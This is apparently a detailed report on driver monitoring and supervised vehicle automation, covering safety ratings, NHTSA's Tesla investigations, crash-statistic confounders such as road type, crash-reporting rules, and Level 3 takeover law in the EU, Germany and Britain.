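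It is also uncertain whether the repeated-glance rule would have helped in San Antonio. Ford's system alerted the driver 8 seconds before the crash, and the detailed record of his gaze begins 3 seconds later. If he watched the road for 2 of those 3 seconds, the count would have restarted, and the 4 seconds he then spent looking at the screen would not have triggered another warning. The limit on single looks would have triggered the earlier alert at least a second sooner, which might have helped more.

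The phone test also has a gap. Euro NCAP checks for phones held up in the driver's view through the windscreen only if they are off to one side, and for phones on the upper part of the wheel only if they are to the left or right of the top. A phone held directly in line with the road, as in the NTSB's reconstruction, appears to fall outside the test.

Before testing, the carmaker submits a technical file on how its system detects each kind of distraction. For the warning tests, the laboratory spot-checks at least half of the places where the carmaker claims to detect a driver's gaze, excluding driving-related glances such as those at a mirror. A test driver looks at the chosen place, then back at the road after the warning. These tests can verify that warnings arrive on time but cannot show how owners will behave after receiving hundreds of them.

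### The IIHS ratings

IIHS rates monitoring together with other safeguards against misuse. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor gaze and hand position, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. It must also be impossible to use above 80 mph or with automatic emergency braking switched off.

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists 14 systems, of which one is acceptable, two are marginal and 11 are poor. These are five of them:

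| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

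None of the 14 systems earned a good score for driver monitoring, and only Ford's two were rated acceptable. One of them, BlueCruise, still rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use it with automatic emergency braking turned off.

The rating covers the 2021–24 Mach-E, the model in both fatal crashes, so the system that missed a phone and accepted 0.2-second glances had one of the two best monitoring scores. A system can evidently earn an acceptable score and still fail seriously. The ratings compare safeguards with one another, and IIHS has not shown that cars with higher scores crash less often.

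### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. Before closing the investigation in April 2024, it reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system with so few restrictions on its use.

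In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automated steering, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 to examine whether Tesla's recall had worked. It had received reports of crashes in cars with the update, and counted 20 of them in a letter to Tesla the following month. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

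The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every failure of supervision, but no update to two million cars could be expected to do that. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on similar roads before and after the update. A clearer weakness is that drivers can undo part of the remedy, and those most likely to do so may be the ones who need it most.

The IIHS scores for Tesla do not reflect the recall, since they are for software released earlier in 2023.

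Tesla has since relaxed some of its demands on drivers. In 2024 it began letting users of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) keep their hands off the wheel as long as the cabin camera detected that they were watching the road. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in reply to a question on X that the latest version allowed texting at the wheel, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Most US states prohibit texting while driving. Musk did not say how long a driver could look at a phone before getting a warning, but he told owners that an activity incompatible with continuous supervision was sometimes acceptable.

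### What regulators require

The EU has required gaze-based distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extended the requirement to all new vehicles in July 2026, according to the NTSB. The systems must work in both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's stricter limits are voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but a carmaker that wants a top rating has a reason to meet them.

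The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. In July 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could write a standard on its own. NHTSA presented early research results at a public meeting that November.

The NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA on 14 April to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 automation. The systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away from the road as short as possible. The NTSB can only make recommendations to NHTSA and to carmakers such as Ford, so until NHTSA acts, each carmaker largely decides how long a driver in the United States may look away.

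### What drivers learn from the warnings

Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers' responses to warnings change with experience. They lent the 2020 Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, trained them for an hour and a half, and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 warnings went beyond the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

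Many of the warnings went to drivers who were already following the rule by keeping at least one hand on the wheel. This was true of about half of the first-stage warnings where the video showed the driver's hands, and of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Those drivers were apparently not turning the wheel enough for the torque sensor to detect it.

| Estimated for 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
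|---|---|---|
| Warnings that stopped at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The fall in escalated warnings is the study's best evidence that monitoring works. Lockouts also fell, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. The driver with 12 lockouts responded faster as the month went on, so the threat of losing Autopilot may deter even people who misuse it persistently. But after a lockout, three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood what had happened.

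Other changes suggest that drivers were learning the timing of the warnings. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel around first-stage warnings rose by 33 percentage points. The shares spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended. IIHS president David Harkey argued in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers will nudge the wheel regularly if a car teaches them to equate that with attention.

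The warnings briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage warning, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. During the warning, most of the lost road-viewing time went to the central screen, where Tesla displays the message. A driver who reads it and nudges the wheel has complied with the warning, but may know less about the traffic than before it appeared.

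Whether replacing a few long lapses with many short ones makes driving safer depends partly on the total time drivers are distracted. Multiplying the estimated warning rates by the estimated durations gives about 16 minutes under warning per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth, so the total barely changed while the longest episodes became rarer. That is probably an improvement, since the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away. But the calculation covers only the time when a warning was showing, and Mueller and colleagues did not measure distraction over whole trips.

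The study had no comparison group without warnings, and the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. It also tested only torque sensing. A camera should be harder to satisfy without looking up, though a quick glance can satisfy Ford's timer just as a nudge of the wheel satisfies a torque sensor.

On this evidence, monitoring is worth having because it interrupts long lapses, including those of the few people who would otherwise ignore the road for half a minute. It has not been shown to keep drivers aware of hazards. To test that, researchers would have to check what drivers had noticed after responding to a warning, or compare how they handled the same hazard under strict and lenient monitoring.

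### Designs that rely less on warnings

One alternative is to give the driver more to do. Cooperative steering, for example, keeps the automation on when the driver adjusts the steering. An IIHS survey found that owners of cars with this feature were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to expect to stay hands-free in situations most people would find unnerving. Their answers may not match what they do on the road, and the approach offers little to people who bought a hands-free system so they could let go of the wheel.

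Another is to use the camera to adjust the car's collision warnings and braking. Euro NCAP awards points to cars that warn of a collision or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. The change must take effect within a second of the driver looking away, well before a distraction warning would sound. At 80 km/h, the top speed in these tests, a car travels about 4 metres in 0.2 seconds. A carmaker that offers this may also silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. The earlier braking helps only if the car detects the obstacle in time, which neither Mach-E did.

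## Crash statistics on supervised automation

No published study has shown that a driver using Level 2 automation crashes less often than the same driver would without it. Cars with Level 2 crash less often than the average car, but they are also newer and usually have automatic emergency braking, and their owners use the automation mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Studies have to separate the effects of these differences from any effect of the automation.

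### What emergency braking already prevents

There is strong evidence that forward collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes. Studies cited in *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a report for IIHS, found reductions of up to half. Lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts out of its lane, reduces the relevant crashes by about 7 to 12 percent.

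Level 2 adds continuous control of speed, following distance and lane position. In principle, this could prevent dangerous situations that a last-second intervention would come too late to resolve. But Level 2 systems use sensors similar to those in emergency braking systems and miss many of the same hazards.

Level 2 could also prevent few additional crashes. Rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstate highways made up 6 percent of police-reported US crashes in 2021. If drivers used Level 2 for half their miles on those roads, even a perfect system would prevent about 3 percent of all crashes, and emergency braking would prevent some of those anyway.

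Nine carmakers, not including Tesla, have begun to pool their data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which they work with NHTSA. The partnership found that 54 percent of 2023 models from the participating companies had lane centring. The NTSB cites the partnership's earlier work as evidence that emergency braking is beneficial, but considers any further benefit from Level 2 automation uncertain.

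### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction.

On BMWs, warning and braking reduced these claims by 13 percent, or by 25 percent on cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centring made no difference. The cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, however, because those cars also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and on some models worked at higher speeds.

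IIHS points out that insurance claims data cannot show whether a Level 2 system was in use or what kind of road the car was on. Any benefit on motorways could go undetected among the many claims for minor collisions in town.

### Nissans and BMWs on motorways

Cicchino therefore looked only at the crashes that Level 2 should prevent, on the roads where drivers mostly use it. The study used police reports from 17 states on Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. Cicchino counted rear-end crashes in which the Nissan struck another vehicle and, for both groups of vehicles, lane departures that ended in a single-vehicle crash or a sideswipe.

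Cicchino estimated mileage from odometer readings and controlled for state, model, model year, and the driver's age and sex. The BMW analysis also controlled for two advanced headlight features. The table compares cars that had Level 2 with cars that had only the corresponding crash avoidance system. A ratio of 0.74 means 26 percent fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets give the 95 percent confidence interval.

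| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer crashes on motorways, but something else about these cars or their owners was probably reducing crashes. The difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and where it can centre the car only when following another vehicle. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the difference in lane departures on motorways was greatest in the dark and Cicchino did not know which Rogues had them.

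This check is limited because Cicchino had each car's total mileage but not its mileage on each type of road. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did a larger share of their driving on motorways than other Rogue owners, the calculated benefit would be too large on slow roads and too small on motorways. But this would explain the whole rear-end result only if the share of their driving on slow roads was 43 percent lower than other Rogue owners', which seems a large difference between people who bought the same model.

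Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that Level 2 prevents crashes. That is fair, but the study also provides little evidence that Level 2 has no effect, because nobody knew how often drivers switched it on. In one trial of Volvos, drivers used Level 2 for between 8 and 20 percent of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. If the BMW drivers used theirs for 15 percent, a system that halved crashes while in use would give an overall ratio of about 0.93, and one that doubled them would give 1.15. Both figures are within the confidence interval for BMW.

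Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. Limited use of the system may have diluted any effect in this comparison too. In another study, LeBlanc and colleagues found that 28 percent of cars equipped with Super Cruise never used it. They also found that hard braking was less common with the system on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

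### Tesla's eightfold advantage

Tesla's cars record whether the automation was on, which is data these researchers lacked. According to Electrek, Tesla reported in 2026 that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had one major collision per 5.3 million miles, about eight times the distance of 660,000 miles per major collision for the average US driver.

Much of the gap between Teslas under supervised automation and the US average also appears when Teslas are driven manually. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as emergency braking. That is 3.3 times the US average distance between major collisions. Teslas under supervised automation go about 2.4 times as far between major collisions as manually driven ones.

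Part of the factor of 3.3 comes from how Tesla defines a crash. Tesla counts a collision in its own cars as major only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and many of those are milder. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected in a letter to NHTSA that a federal category for airbag deployments was available (Office of Senator Markey (2026)).

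Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* summarises a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's safety statistics were inflated threefold. If that factor applies to the US average, the average driver goes about 2 million miles between comparable collisions, almost as far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

Tesla replies that the federal data also leave out crashes that nobody reports to the police, which makes ordinary drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. The unreported share is probably lower for crashes that require a tow truck.

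Vehicle age matters too. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* points out that the average car on US roads is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Teslas without active safety features, mostly early models, averaged one major collision every 855,000 miles.

Driver age has a smaller effect. In one survey, fewer than 1 percent of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11 percent higher if its drivers had the same age distribution as the country's drivers.

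Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of these problems, but not the effect of road type. Tesla calls this the most direct and statistically valid comparison.

### How road type can create a benefit

Suppose a Level 2 system has no effect on safety, so that drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles elsewhere, whether the system is on or off. Suppose also that they use it mainly on motorways.

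| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90 million | 30 million |
| Other miles | 10 million | 70 million |
| Motorway crashes | 90 | 30 |
| Other crashes | 20 | 140 |
| Total crashes per 100 million miles | 110 | 170 |

The system appears to prevent 35 percent of crashes, although it prevents none.

Much of Autopilot's reported safety advantage comes from the roads it is used on. Goodall examined Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021, in which cars on Autopilot had 43 percent fewer crashes per mile than Teslas using only active safety features. In an MIT study of Tesla drivers, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. A large national study of ordinary drivers had found about twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. After Goodall corrected for the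 difference in roads, Autopilot's advantage fell to 10 percent.

The 10 percent figure is an average of results that varied by quarter. The corrected crash rate was higher with Autopilot in two of the 11 quarters and about a third lower in the first quarter of 2020.

The correction also depends heavily on which crashes it uses. Goodall took the twofold ratio from severe and police-reportable crashes, but Tesla counts only crashes in which airbags or other restraints deployed. In the national study, airbag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, and using that ratio would leave Autopilot's 43 percent advantage almost unchanged. However, the study included only about nine airbag crashes after weighting for age.

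In Tesla's own 2025 figures, which are based on thousands of crashes, manual drivers had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. With that ratio, Goodall's method would turn Autopilot's advantage into a disadvantage of about a third. This calculation shows that the early reports could not establish a benefit. It is not evidence that Autopilot was dangerous, because it mixes data from different years and different definitions of a highway.

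According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023), Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 and sorted all driving into two categories, with and without Autopilot. The revision removed the separate figures for manual driving with active safety features, which are the fairest comparison for Autopilot.

### Tesla's strongest evidence

Tesla has since published much better data in a filing to support European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The filing, *Article 39*, reports major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 separately for four classes of road. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features.

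| Road class | Collisions with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Over all roads, the collision rate with Full Self-Driving was 61 percent lower. Part of that comes from road type, because 63 percent of its miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent of manual miles. If manual drivers had used the same mix of roads, their rate would have been:

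0.631 × 0.213 + 0.105 × 0.459 + 0.221 × 0.760 + 0.043 × 0.999 ≈ 0.39 per million miles

The rate with Full Self-Driving was 0.20, still 49 percent lower. The differences are too large to be due to chance, and road class does not explain them.

The early European results are also favourable. From 10 April to 26 July 2026, Tesla reported no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles with the system on and 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving, according to EVwire (2026). At the manual rate, 26.0 million miles would have produced between eight and nine collisions, so luck is unlikely to explain this result either. But all these drivers were new to the system, and in the Volvo field trial two of the three groups were unusually careful during their first weeks.

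### What could still explain the difference

Tesla acknowledges that the North American comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers turn off Full Self-Driving when conditions become difficult, as drivers in field studies did with earlier systems, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

If a tenth of highway miles were ten times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers always drove those miles by hand, a system with no effect would appear to cut collisions by about 47 percent, slightly more than Tesla's figure for highways. That assumption is extreme, so this kind of selection more likely explains part of the difference than all of it, but only Tesla has the data to find out.

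The cars and drivers may differ too. The Full Self-Driving figures come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. Tesla mentions no such limit for the manual group, so that group may include older cars. People who use the system may also be more careful drivers than those who do not.

Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment, but not one in which the driver takes over seven seconds before impact because the car has chosen the wrong lane. A much longer window would include more crashes that the driver caused after taking over. Tesla could publish results for several windows to show whether the choice of window affects the crash count much.

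Tesla's statistics may omit some serious crashes. Apart from airbag deployments, Tesla records a collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 39 mph, the speed of the Tempe crash, slows by only about 2 km/h. The senators pointed out that Tesla's data may also omit crashes that destroy the car's transmitter. Both gaps also affect manually driven Teslas, so they distort the comparison with the US average more than the comparison between Teslas.

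Even if Full Self-Driving really does halve collisions under supervision, that would not show that the car is safe without it.

Critics can also mistake a change in road type for a decline in safety. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous newsletter author Motorhead (2026) argues that Tesla's miles per collision are getting worse, and notes that the share of Full Self-Driving miles off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. If collision rates on each type of road stayed at 2025 levels, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent. Motorhead also counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, far more than a year earlier, but Full Self-Driving mileage also grew, from 14 million miles a day at the start of the year to 29 million in late April, according to Electrek.

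### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers since 2021 to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. A crash qualifies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of the following applies:

- somebody died;
- somebody went to hospital;
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
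- a vehicle needed towing.

Since June 2025, carmakers have had five days to report a crash after learning of it. The reports do not require evidence that the automation caused the crash, so they include cases in which another driver hit a Tesla that was operating correctly.

By December 2025 Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total. The next two carmakers had submitted 99 and 60, and nine had submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla's monthly number of reports has continued to rise. It reached a record 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*).

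These counts depend on how well each carmaker detects crashes, so they do not show that Teslas crash more. Tesla's cars notify the company of crashes automatically, and these notifications were the source of 83 percent of its reports. Ford's data transmissions did not include airbag deployment, so the company relied on other sources, such as the forum post about the San Antonio crash. If two carmakers each had 100 qualifying crashes, but one detected 90 and the other detected 10, the first would look nine times as dangerous.

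The order also does not require carmakers to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive with Level 2 on. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Tesla owners may use Level 2 much more than other drivers, which would increase the number of reports even if each mile were safer. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it has not adjusted the data for exposure.

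Tesla's redactions in the reports on the two Teslas that stopped in live traffic lanes included the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating area, according to Popa. Without the version, outside researchers cannot tell whether crashes rose or fell after an update. The Dutch regulator, which approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

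### The call for recorders

US rules for crash recorders do not require a car to record whether Level 2 automation was on. In 2024 NHTSA extended the recording period from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash but added nothing about automation. It planned another rule that would have covered automation, then dropped it in 2025. In the European Union, recorders must store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

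In 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's criteria, and to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults. This would make crash counts more comparable between carmakers, but it would not supply the missing mileage. The NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report miles driven with automation on, but NHTSA never did. The senators have now asked for mileage too, along with road type and operating conditions.

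### A study that would settle the question

A large carmaker could run a randomised trial by recruiting owners of the same model and making Level 2 automation available to half of them, leaving emergency braking on in every car. It would then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the automation was on at the time, and use police and insurance records to find crashes the cars did not report.

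Counting every crash, whether or not the system was on, solves two of the main problems in Tesla's data. A driver who switches the system off in heavy rain would stay in the Level 2 group, so difficult miles would not shift to the comparison group. It also would not matter whether a driver took over five seconds or 30 seconds before impact.

The trial would need about 1.7 billion miles in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in major collisions, assuming the rate for manually driven Teslas on highways. If drivers used the system for 40 percent of their miles, a 20 percent reduction while it was on would lower their overall collision rate by only 8 percent, and each group would need about 11 billion miles. The Teslas in the filing covered about 12.6 billion highway miles in North America in the first ten months of 2025, so a trial with groups that large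 would take a fleet of that size about a year and a half. Including minor collisions would shorten it.

Owners who had paid for the system might object to losing it for that long. A carmaker could instead randomise the order in which cars receive a new system and compare those that have it with those still waiting. This trial would be easier to run, but it would mostly measure the first weeks of use, before drivers have had time to become complacent.

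## The law of human takeover

When an automated car crashes, a court may have to decide whether the person at the wheel should have taken over in time. At Level 2, the law treats that person as the driver throughout. At Level 3, it lets them look away from the road, and countries differ on how much responsibility the person regains once the car signals them to take over.

Several bodies of law can apply to the same crash. Approval rules set what a car must be able to do before it can be sold. Traffic and criminal law determine whom the state can punish, and civil law determines who compensates the injured. These can lead to different results, so a carmaker may have to pay part of the damages for a crash in which only the driver committed an offence.

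### A Level 3 handover under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international approval rule for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020). The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), the version in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

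Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's own screen at 130 km/h as the car approaches the exit where its automation has to end. The system switches on only if the driver is in the driver's seat, belted and available to take over. It then keeps checking for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two kinds within the past 30 seconds. Someone absorbed in a film would meet this standard, which is much lower than attention to the road.

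For a planned event such as an exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. A car that travels for ten seconds at 130 km/h and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared covers about 520 metres. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The request to take over combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and any film the car is showing stops at once. Within four seconds the car must make the warning more insistent. It keeps driving in the meantime, though it may slow down. If the person takes hold of the wheel, the system hands over control once it confirms that they are attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. Steering firmly enough also ends the automation, so a startled person could still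 take control before understanding the traffic.

If the person does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request begins before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre. It may start immediately after a severe failure of the car or the system. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights, normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

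A driver who falls asleep could travel much further before the car stops. The table assumes the carmaker uses the longest intervals the regulation allows for the checks and then starts the manoeuvre at the earliest permitted moment.

| Time since the last sign that the person was available | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request |
| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent |
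| 55 s | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 64 s | Comes to a stop from 130 km/h |

The car would cover more than 2 kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only because the system has to drive safely without help. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed and, in an emergency, brake as hard as necessary without waiting for the person.

Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to stop if the driver does not respond, although most drivers are expected to. The slowest participants in the German test-track experiment took longer than ten seconds to take over, so a car that met the regulation would already have begun to stop.

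The regulation sets requirements for cars and leaves the driver's duties to national law, but it requires a recorder that shows how the person and the system interacted. This record should help a court establish who was driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules went further in June 2026 and approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

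### Level 2 and UN Regulation 171

Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, the driver remains responsible throughout. Because the driver never legally hands anything over, there is no takeover window.

Many of the technical requirements for Level 2 systems are correspondingly weaker. A Level 3 car must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, whereas a Level 2 system that detects a risk of collision must only "aim to" avoid it or make it less severe. The carmaker must list the limits of what the system can handle, but the system need not detect all of them if the carmaker can justify to the approval authority why this is safe. The regulation treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation when a system cannot fully comply with every country's traffic rules.

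The regulation also states that this compensation is doubtful. Its introduction warns that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. The regulation requires monitoring of the driver's hands, eyes or both, but states that monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind. It also requires carmakers to provide educational material, but states that no approval authority can guarantee that drivers will understand it.

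It also sets requirements for the car and its maker. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the Level 2 system may not switch it off (Uber had done so in Tempe). Carmakers must design the system so that a driver has time to react and can safely correct its actions. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car must bring itself to a stop.

### Tesla's approval in the European Union

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands in April 2026. RDW stressed that the car "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grasp it immediately, and they may not read a newspaper.

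The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD relies partly on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows new technology that does not fit existing rules if it is at least as safe as those rules require. Ford obtained permission for hands-free BlueCruise the same way. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* explains that other member states can recognise the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves. About eleven approvals could therefore rest on one assessment.

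RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a substantial assessment, with more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. RDW compared the system with recent Teslas that lacked it and made Tesla report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", though RDW did not explain what would count as relevant.

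Outsiders cannot check much of this because the safety review is confidential. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denies Tesla's data were misleading. RDW first called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but later called it "at least as safe". RDW also considers the American and European versions not comparable, so Tesla's favourable North American collision figures are weaker evidence for the European system's safety than they may seem.

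France and Germany were among the countries that pressed for changes. Tesla tightened its driver monitoring and cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 percent, a change that RDW approved in November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The original text of Regulation 171 did not let drivers set a default speed above the limit.

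The member states are due to vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving technology on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, and that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals already granted.

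The vote will affect other carmakers too. If the states approve the system, the European Commission must propose matching changes to Regulation 171. In its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council objects that this turns an exemption for one product into a major policy decision made in private. This procedural objection would stand even if the system proved safe.

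### Germany's duty to stay ready

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let the driver of a Level 3 car turn away from the traffic. That person is still legally the driver and must remain alert enough to take over "without undue delay" after a takeover request, or when they recognise, or obviously should recognise, that conditions no longer suit the system.

The Act does not set a time limit in seconds for taking over. In German law, delay is undue only if it is blameworthy, so a driver who takes six seconds to look up and check the mirrors probably complies, while one who finishes an email first probably does not. The duty to remain alert rules out sleeping but not looking at the car's built-in screen. However, the Act does not expressly lift the separate ban on using a handheld phone at the wheel.

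The duty to notice obvious problems is harder to reconcile with permission to look away. A burst tyre or repeated honking should alert somebody watching a film, but a missing lane marking would not. If courts interpreted "obvious" from the viewpoint of a person watching the road, a Level 3 user would have to keep watching it too, as a Level 2 supervisor must.

In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to an injured person regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not to blame. Germany doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million where automation causes the harm. If the system was defective, the insurer can try to recover what it paid from the carmaker.

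### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 stops treating the person in the driver's seat as the driver while an authorised system is driving. That person is instead a "user-in-charge" and has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour.

The immunity continues after a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, until the user takes control or the transition period ends. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not. A slow reaction within the period is therefore not a driving offence. A user who sleeps through the period loses the immunity when the period ends, and may be responsible as a driver for what follows.

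The user keeps other duties throughout, including having insurance and being fit to drive. Changes to Britain's Highway Code in 2022 anticipated this division by letting users of self-driving cars watch built-in screens but not use handheld phones.

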